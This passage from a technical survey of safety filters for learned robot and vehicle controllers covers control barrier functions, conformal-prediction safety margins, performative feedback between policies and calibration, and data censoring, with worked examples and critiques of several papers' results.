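The decision module also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it does so as soon as that controller's next command looks safe, the two controllers may alternate rapidly at the boundary. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) keeps the fallback in control for a minimum time so that the system can settle. In the design by Jäger and colleagues, the fallback instead stays in control until the robot is well inside a smaller region around the path.

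### Changing the command as little as possible

Switching discards the learned controller's whole command, even when a small correction would be enough. Many safety filters make that correction with a control barrier function h. Like a predicate, h is positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. In addition, every state in the region must have some available command a that satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,a) \ge -r\,h(x).$$

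Here f(x, a) is the rate at which the state changes, so the left side is the rate at which h changes. The engineer chooses the positive number r. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the edge of the region, more slowly near it, and not at all at the edge. If the condition holds throughout a run, h at time t is at least its starting value times $e^{-rt}$, so h never becomes negative.

At each step, the filter takes the learned controller's command π(x) and solves

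$$\min_a \|a-\pi(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,a) \ge -r\,h(x).$$

If π(x) already meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

Suppose a drone must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall and its command a is its speed towards the wall. Then h is the distance minus 0.5 m, and h falls at rate a. With r = 1 per second, the condition becomes a ≤ h. At 2.5 m from the wall, the drone may approach at up to 2 m/s, so the filter reduces a command of 3 m/s to 2 m/s and doesn't change a command of 1 m/s. At 1 m from the wall, the limit is 0.5 m/s.

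### Allowing for model error

The filter needs to know f, but an engineer often has only a model $\hat f$ fitted to data. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, bound the difference with conformal prediction. The score of each calibration run is the largest model error during the run:

$$R^{(i)} = \sup_{t \in [0,T]} \|f(x_t,a_t)-\hat f(x_t,a_t)\|$$

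Ranking the scores gives C. An error of size C can make h fall faster than predicted by at most $\|\nabla h(x)\|\,C$, so the filter enforces

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot \hat f(x,a) - \|\nabla h(x)\|\,C \ge -r\,h(x).$$

This is constraint tightening applied to the rate of change of h. If the model error stays within C, the true system meets the original condition, so a run that starts in the safe region stays there until time T with probability at least 1 − δ. In the drone example, if unmodelled wind gives C = 0.3 m/s, the speed limit at 2.5 m from the wall falls from 2 to 1.7 m/s.

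Hsu and Tsukamoto tested the filter on a simulated car whose main controller aims for 20 m/s behind another car driving at 15 m/s. The simulated car had to keep a gap of at least one second's travel. With δ = 0.05 and a horizon of five seconds, C was 0.102. In 30 runs from different starting states, the corrected filter kept the gap, while an ordinary filter using the same model let it become too short. With their value of r = 2, the correction adds only about 7 cm to the gap when the car follows at a steady distance.

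They apply the same idea, which they call conformal robustness, to stability. A Lyapunov function E is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, and a controller that keeps E falling brings the system to the target. The corrected condition is

$$\nabla E(x)\cdot \hat f(x,a) + \|\nabla E(x)\|\,C \le -r\,E(x),$$

which makes E fall at least exponentially whenever the model error stays within C. For a simulated pendulum that a motor must hold upright, the bound was C = 0.196 with δ = 0.1. The corrected controller kept E below the required curve for five seconds in 30 runs, and the uncorrected one did not.

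The stability condition becomes hard to meet near the target, because E shrinks with the square of the distance while the correction shrinks only in proportion to the distance. The correction therefore becomes large relative to E, and in some states close to upright, no motor command satisfies the condition. Hsu and Tsukamoto allow for violations and bound them with a second set of calibration runs, which adds a second failure probability. The guarantee is then that the pendulum gets close to upright, which is probably all an engineer needs. *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies a similar bound to contraction certificates, which show that neighbouring runs converge.

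None of Hsu and Tsukamoto's tests included a shift between calibration and deployment. They suggest weighted conformal prediction for that case. Their guarantee also assumes that scores from the calibration runs are exchangeable with the score of a filtered run, even though the filter changes which states the system visits.

### A filter for a robot among moving agents

An earlier filter applies the conformal bound to forecasts of other agents' positions instead of to the robot's own dynamics. In *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) started with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. A neural network forecasts the other agents' positions for the next seven steps, or 0.7 seconds. A second network, the filter, learns to follow the original controller's planned path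 while staying at least 0.5 m plus the conformal bound C from every forecast position.

The table shows results from 1,000 simulated runs per controller with four other agents. ORCA is a more cautious, hand-designed method for avoiding collisions.

| Controller | Collisions | Runs that timed out | Mean time to goal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 49 | 14 | 7.50 |
| Learned, with filter | 10 | 8 | 8.28 |
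| ORCA | 3 | 27 | 8.68 |
| ORCA, with filter | 2 | 15 | 8.41 |

The filter prevented about 80% of the learned controller's collisions and made its trips about 10% longer. With a filter that assumed normally distributed forecast errors, trips took 10.05 seconds. But ORCA without a filter collided less often than the filtered learned controller, so an engineer who cares mainly about collisions would do better with ORCA.

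Strawn and colleagues write that their 10 collisions in 1,000 runs match their risk tolerance of δ = 0.01, but the conformal guarantee doesn't explain the match. Their procedure divides δ over the 80 steps of a run, so C is finite only with at least 7,999 calibration runs. They had 1,000, so the finite bounds they used must have come from a weaker setting. The filter network also learned the distance rule through a penalty during training, and nothing enforces the rule at run time. The experiment is still good evidence that the filter helps under the tested conditions, which included no deliberate shift.

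### Shielding a flight controller under stress

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) tested a learned controller under distribution shift. The controller sets the throttle of a simulated F-16 whose only changing states are airspeed and engine power. The specification requires the airspeed to stay within a band around its target for the last few seconds of each one-minute run. A shield forecasts the airspeed over six steps, adds a conformal margin and picks a throttle setting that keeps the worst-case robustness margin positive. If no setting does, the shield picks the one with the largest worst-case robustness margin.

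The controller was trained once and then tested under progressively harder conditions. The hardest test used a different aerodynamic model, limited the throttle, added noise and delay, and changed the target speed during the run. The table gives the number of violations in 20 runs. The rule-based shield only limits how fast the throttle can move.

| Conditions | Permitted speed error | No shield | Rule-based shield | Conformal shield |
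|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild stress | 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate stress | 3% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong stress | 2% | 8 | 5 | 1 |

The drawback was a slower response. When the target speed changed from 500 to 450 feet per second under nominal conditions, the aircraft settled in 2.3 seconds without a shield, 4.7 seconds with the rule-based shield and 6.3 seconds with the conformal one.

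The drop from eight violations to one is unlikely to be luck, but with only 20 runs each, the difference between five and one could be. The conformal shield looks ahead and the rule-based shield doesn't, so the forecasts alone might account for the improvement. Testing a shield with the same forecasts and C = 0 would have shown how much the conformal margin contributed.

Beirami and Islam's calibration doesn't support their description of the result as a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift. They compute C from errors at individual time steps of nominal runs, with δ = 0.30 for a forecast one step ahead. Over six steps, the failure probabilities add up to more than 1, so there is no guarantee for the whole forecast even without a shift.

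### Warning a test pilot

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) leaves the response to a human. Test pilots fly aircraft whose exact dynamics are still unknown, and they need to know when to abort a manoeuvre. The monitor forecasts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead and compares the forecast with states from earlier safe and unsafe simulated runs. It raises an alarm if the forecast is too similar to the unsafe ones.

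The calibration set contains 50 runs, all unsafe, so the guarantee limits missed warnings. Of the runs that become unsafe, the share that get no alarm at least 0.25 seconds beforehand should be at most δ. Detectors calibrated on successful runs limit false alarms instead.

In the simulations, a run counted as unsafe once the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from ten separate datasets and tested it on 500 runs. The miss rate stayed below its target, and most safe runs raised no alarm across a wide range of targets. Checking the forecast sideways acceleration directly raised fewer false alarms, but this check works only when engineers can write the safety limit as a simple formula.

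Nobody acted on the alarms in the study, so violation counts with and without intervention can't be compared. The study also doesn't test a distribution shift, because the test and calibration aircraft came from the same range of simulated dynamics. The short warning time is the bigger obstacle to practical use. The alarm gives a quarter of a second of warning, which is roughly how long a person takes to react to a simple signal. That leaves no time to move the controls or for the aircraft to respond.

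### When no safe command remains

A wider interval makes a filter intervene earlier and more often. Suppose the drone at the wall can slow down but can't fly backwards. With C = 0.3 m/s, no available command meets the corrected condition once the drone is closer than 0.8 m to the wall. With C = 1.5 m/s, that distance grows to 2 m, so the drone could never deliver a parcel to a shelf 1 m from the wall. Correcting C for a shift increases the distance further, and once ε reaches δ, no command meets the condition at any distance.

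Jäger and colleagues note that barrier filters can also fail to find a permissible command because they look only one step ahead and may have to satisfy several conflicting limits. Small fluctuations near the edge of the safe region can turn the correction on and off rapidly, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors. An engineer therefore has to decide beforehand what happens when the filter finds no solution. Choosing the least bad command, as Beirami and Islam do, keeps the machine under control but gives up the guarantee. Handing over to a fallback preserves the guarantee only if the state is still recoverable.

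The choice of fallback depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car can stop, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying and could circle in a safe area. The cost-aware adaptive method assumes that a fallback manoeuvre is always available. The fallback and the decision module also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) observes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating system crash that stops the fallback leaves the machine unprotected.

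The shift that triggers the alarm can also weaken the fallback. Rain that obscures the view of a car's camera also lengthens the car's braking distance, and it equally impairs a fallback that uses the same camera. Engineers should therefore test the fallback at the new site, starting from states close to the switching boundary, where it has the least room for error. They can use the binomial limit to calculate how many trials they need for a given failure rate, and they can run these trials safely with a wall that exists only in the car's software.

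## Shifts caused by the controller's own decisions

A planner or filter that uses C changes how the machine moves, and people nearby may react. The calibration runs then no longer match deployment, and using the interval has caused the shift. The planner that steered a robot past simulated pedestrians avoided this problem only by assuming that the robot's actions don't affect how the pedestrians walk.

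### The circle between interval and policy

Suppose engineers record a car passing a crossing at normal speed. Most pedestrians wait, as the forecaster expects, and the largest forecast error is at most 0.6 m in 95% of the recorded runs. The planner then keeps an extra 0.6 m from every forecast position, so the car brakes earlier. Some pedestrians think the slower car is giving way and step out, which makes the forecasts worse.

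Let q(C) be the error that 95% of runs stay within when the car plans with margin C, and suppose that, in metres,

$$q(C) = 0.6 + 0.4\,C.$$

With C = 0.6 m, the car needs a margin of 0.84 m for 95% coverage. If the errors are uniformly distributed from zero upwards, actual coverage is about 68%. Recalibrating on new runs raises C to 0.84 m, but the car then slows further and needs 0.94 m. With repeated recalibration, the bounds approach 1 m, but each one is too small for the policy it produces. If each extra metre of margin added more than a metre to the errors, the bounds would grow without limit.

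Correcting C for a shift of size ε makes C larger, which slows the car again and shifts the pedestrians' behavior again. The correction works only if ε is large enough to cover the pedestrians' response to every policy the planner might adopt.

### Stable points

Machine learning researchers call this circular dependence performative prediction, because the prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model performatively stable if it has the lowest possible error on the data that result from using it, so retraining on those data would return the same model. The corresponding margin at the crossing satisfies q(C) = C and is 1 m.

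Repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Let s be the most the data distribution can move, in Wasserstein distance, per unit change in the model's parameters. Let b be an upper bound on how fast the loss's gradient can change, and let m be the loss's minimum curvature. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining step is at most sb/m times as large as the one before, so the steps shrink toward zero if sb/m is below 1. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three conditions fails.

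Some systems have no stable point. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least ½ and 1 if it predicts less, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes choosing at random among several models, which can be stable on average even when no single model is. For a controller, though, coverage could look acceptable on average even if one policy's interval usually fails.

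Safety is a weaker requirement than stability, because a margin C is valid whenever it is at least q(C). Any margin of 1 m or more is therefore valid at the crossing, and the stable point is the smallest valid margin.

### Updating the policy in limited steps

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) starts with a margin large enough to be safe and reduces it over several rounds. It uses adversarially robust conformal prediction, which adds an allowance to C for a limited change in every run. This allowance is the parameter η from the Lévy–Prokhorov correction with ε = 0, except that it now depends on how much the policy changes.

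Two constants determine the allowance. If the margin C changes by 1 m, the planner's commands change by at most $L_{plan}$. If the commands change by one unit, the other agents' positions change by at most $L_{env}$. A forecast error can therefore grow by at most $G = L_{plan}L_{env}$ per metre of change in C.

1. Plan with margin $C_j$ and carry out the plan K times.
2. Score each run by its largest forecast error and compute a bound $Q_j$, using the Hoeffding correction for an unlucky calibration set. With K = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, this is the 939th smallest score.
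3. Find the smallest new margin that satisfies $C_{j+1} \ge Q_j + G\,|C_{j+1}-C_j|$.
4. Plan again with the new margin.

The third step has a simple solution:

$$C_{j+1} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{Q_j+G\,C_j}{1+G} & \text{if } Q_j \le C_j,\\[2ex] \dfrac{Q_j-G\,C_j}{1-G} & \text{if } Q_j > C_j. \end{cases}$$

The allowance matters most when a smaller margin causes larger errors. Suppose pedestrians jump aside when a car passes close to them, so that q(C) = 1.4 − 0.4C. With a first margin of 3 m, the errors stay within 0.2 m. Plain recalibration would set C to 0.2 m, and the car would then pass so close that the required margin would rise to 1.32 m. With G = 0.5, the update gives (0.2 + 1.5)/1.5 = 1.13 m, and the margin required under the new policy is only 0.95 m.

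With probability at least 1 − β over the K runs, the next policy is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee covers one update at a time. Over a series of updates, the allowed probabilities β of an unlucky calibration set add up.

The guarantee requires a valid first margin, a planner that always finds a path, and commands and reactions that change smoothly. The car must also fix its whole command sequence before the run, so it can't respond to what a pedestrian does. The same policy must always produce the same distribution of pedestrian behaviour. Pedestrians who learn over several months that these cars always stop would break that condition even if the policy never changed.

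Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the margin converges if G is below 1/3 and the sampling error vanishes. When G is above 1/3, their bound allows the margin's distance from the stable point to grow by a factor of up to 2G/(1 − G) per round. The 1/3 limit is stricter than necessary when the first margin is too large. Without sampling error, the margin then stays above the stable point, and its distance from that point is multiplied each round by at most 2G/(1 + G), which is below 1 for every G below 1.

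### Results with a pedestrian and with drones

In the first test, a simulated pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, a reaction the forecaster did not account for, by design. The iterative method met the 90% coverage target throughout, and its margin settled at about 0.78 m. With plain recalibration, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered once the margin had settled. Two methods that never updated their calibration bound used margins of about 0.54 m, and their coverage also fell to nearly zero.

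In the second test, one drone flew among five others, with K = 200 and G = 0.6. The first calibration bound was about 1.31 m, but the update reduced the margin only from 8 m to 3.82 m. After five rounds the margin was 1.02 m. The drone's reward for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, the highest of the four methods.

No method had a collision in the drone test, so the test gives no evidence that the allowance prevents collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves and barely changed their behaviour. The calibration is also flawed because it computes a 90% bound for each of the five drones and uses the largest, which is supposed to cover all five at once. By the union bound, at least one drone could exceed its bound in up to 50% of runs. Using a single score per run would fix this.

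### Barrier and Lyapunov controllers

This circularity can occur even when nobody else is present, because a filter's commands affect the model error that the filter has to allow for. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) constructs a system in which a calibrated barrier filter makes every run unsafe. The state x must stay at or above zero. The model predicts that a positive command raises x, but it actually lowers x.

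The calibration runs use a constant command of −0.3, which raises x, so all of them are safe. With δ = 0.1, calibration on these runs gives C = 1.34. The filter then requires a command of at least 1.34 − 0.5x, which is meant to keep x positive but instead drives x below zero within two seconds in every run. Raising C makes the problem worse, because at x = 0 the filter's command equals C and the model error is 2C.

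The 2026 method uses the same update rule, with the largest model error in a run as the score. It covers both barrier filters and Lyapunov controllers, and the first policy doesn't have to be safe. Requiring G to be below 1 excludes systems like the one in the example, where the error grows faster than the margin. The method also assumes that the true dynamics, the model and the controller all change smoothly, that runs stay within a known region for every margin considered, and that some command always meets the corrected condition.

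The table shows the final round of two simulated tests with a coverage target of 90%. In the first, a robot crosses a maze of 17 round obstacles, and success means avoiding all of them. In the second, a motor must bring a pendulum upright, and success means meeting the stability requirement.

| Test | Rule for C | Final C | Coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | No margin | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
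| Maze | Calibrate once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Maze | Recalibrate every round | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Maze | Iterative update | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Pendulum | No margin | 0 | 0% | 36% |
| Pendulum | Calibrate once | 0.5271 | 98% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Recalibrate every round | 0.5272 | 99% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Iterative update | 0.5282 | 100% | 100% |

Only the iterative update met the coverage target in the maze, but every rule with a margin avoided all the obstacles. These tests show that a margin is necessary, but they do not show that the iterative update is safer than one-time calibration.

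The benefit was clearer in a third test, where a drone had to fly through a corridor between columns. A large margin made the drone brake sharply when it ran out of permitted space, which increased the model error. With C calibrated once at 0.671, the drone got stuck. The iterative method found a margin that let the drone through while keeping the required distance from the columns.

### Measuring the sensitivity

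The guarantees depend on G. The 2025 paper derives a formula for $L_{env}$ from limits on how fast the dynamics can change, but the value it gives grows exponentially with the length of the run. In the pedestrian test, the car's command is its velocity and a run has 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. Even if the car always stays at least 0.8 m from the pedestrian, the formula gives an $L_{env}$ of about 190 m per m/s. By this bound, a change of 1 cm/s in the car's velocity could move the pedestrian by up to 1.9 m.

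If an extra metre of margin shifts the car's path by a metre at some point in the five-second run, the velocity must change by at least 0.2 m/s, so G would be at least 38. The update formula requires G below 1, so the experiment must have used a much smaller value. The 2026 paper's experiments set G to 0.3 for the maze, 0.6 for the drone and 0.8 for the pendulum.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the constants by trying a range of margins and taking the steepest change between any two. The estimate adds its own chance of error to β. Engineers can replay the same pedestrian with the same intentions against two policies only in a simulator, so the estimate describes the simulator's pedestrians. A pedestrian who steps out only if the car slows below a certain speed has no finite $L_{env}$, because a tiny change in the car's speed can change where that person is by several metres.

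Engineers could estimate the slope of q(C) instead. The guarantee requires only a limit on how fast this quantile changes, and different people can take part in the runs for each margin. Individual thresholds also matter less, because they vary from person to person, so the quantile may still change gradually. But the engineers still have to assume that the quantile doesn't change abruptly between the margins they tried.

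### Simpler alternatives

Engineers can avoid the sensitivity constants by fixing the policy before they calibrate. They choose a margin, say 1.2 m, run the finished policy with it, and count the runs in which the error exceeds 1.2 m. If the margin passes, they deploy exactly that policy. By the binomial limit, 59 runs without a miss show at least 95% coverage with 95% confidence. If the margin fails, they try a larger one on new runs. If they allow up to five attempts, a margin needs 90 runs without a miss to pass.

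The policy can be fixed before calibration because C only has to be at least as large as the calibrated bound. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose, since the filter is supposed to use the calibrated bound, but their objection would hold only if C had to equal that bound. Neither of their papers compares the iterative method with this check. The check's disadvantage is that the test runs use a policy with no guarantee yet, so they need a simulator, a closed track or a safety driver. The iterative method gives a guarantee before the first run of each new policy, if G is right.

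Engineers can also use plain recalibration to reach a final policy, then freeze it and test it on new runs. The test result is valid for that policy, but the earlier policies may be unsafe, as the early rounds of the pedestrian test show.

A third option is to include the interaction in the forecast. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, alternate between planning the robot's path and calibrating forecasts of how people will move in response. They report that in simulated crowds the method strikes a good balance between efficient navigation, consideration for people and accurate uncertainty estimates. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that the safety guarantee holds only once the alternation has converged, which it may never do. Still, a forecaster that accounts for slow cars encouraging people to cross should make smaller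 errors when the car slows, which weakens the circular dependence between the car's behaviour and the forecast errors. The forecaster can learn this effect only from runs in which the car's behaviour varied.

### What a filter hides

A safety filter also changes which data engineers can collect. When it takes over, they can't observe what the learned controller would have done next, so the data are censored. If the filter prevents every collision, the records contain none, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the learned controller no longer needs the filter. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable points to echo chambers for a similar reason, since the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

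Censoring does no harm if the engineer wants a bound for the learned controller and filter together and changes neither, but it can make a bound for the learned controller alone too low. Suppose the filter takes over in 30 of 1,000 flights, mostly in strong gusts, and the engineer discards those flights. With δ = 0.05, C is the 923rd smallest of the remaining 970 scores, so 47 scores exceed it. If the scores for the 30 discarded flights would also have exceeded C without the filter, the miss rate over all 1,000 flights is 7.7%, above the 5% target.

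A cautious remedy is to give every interrupted flight an infinite score. C is then the 951st smallest of 1,000 scores. It can't be smaller than the value the engineer would have found by letting every flight continue, so the coverage guarantee still holds. But if the filter takes over in 100 flights, C is infinite, even if most of those interventions were unnecessary.

To learn what would happen without the filter's interventions, engineers can let the learned controller continue after a random fifth of the filter's warnings, at a test site where the obstacles exist only in software. They then count each of those runs five times to account for the interrupted ones. In normal operation, engineers should record how often the filter intervenes as well as how often the system fails, because the intervention rate can rise long before the first collision if the learned controller gets worse.
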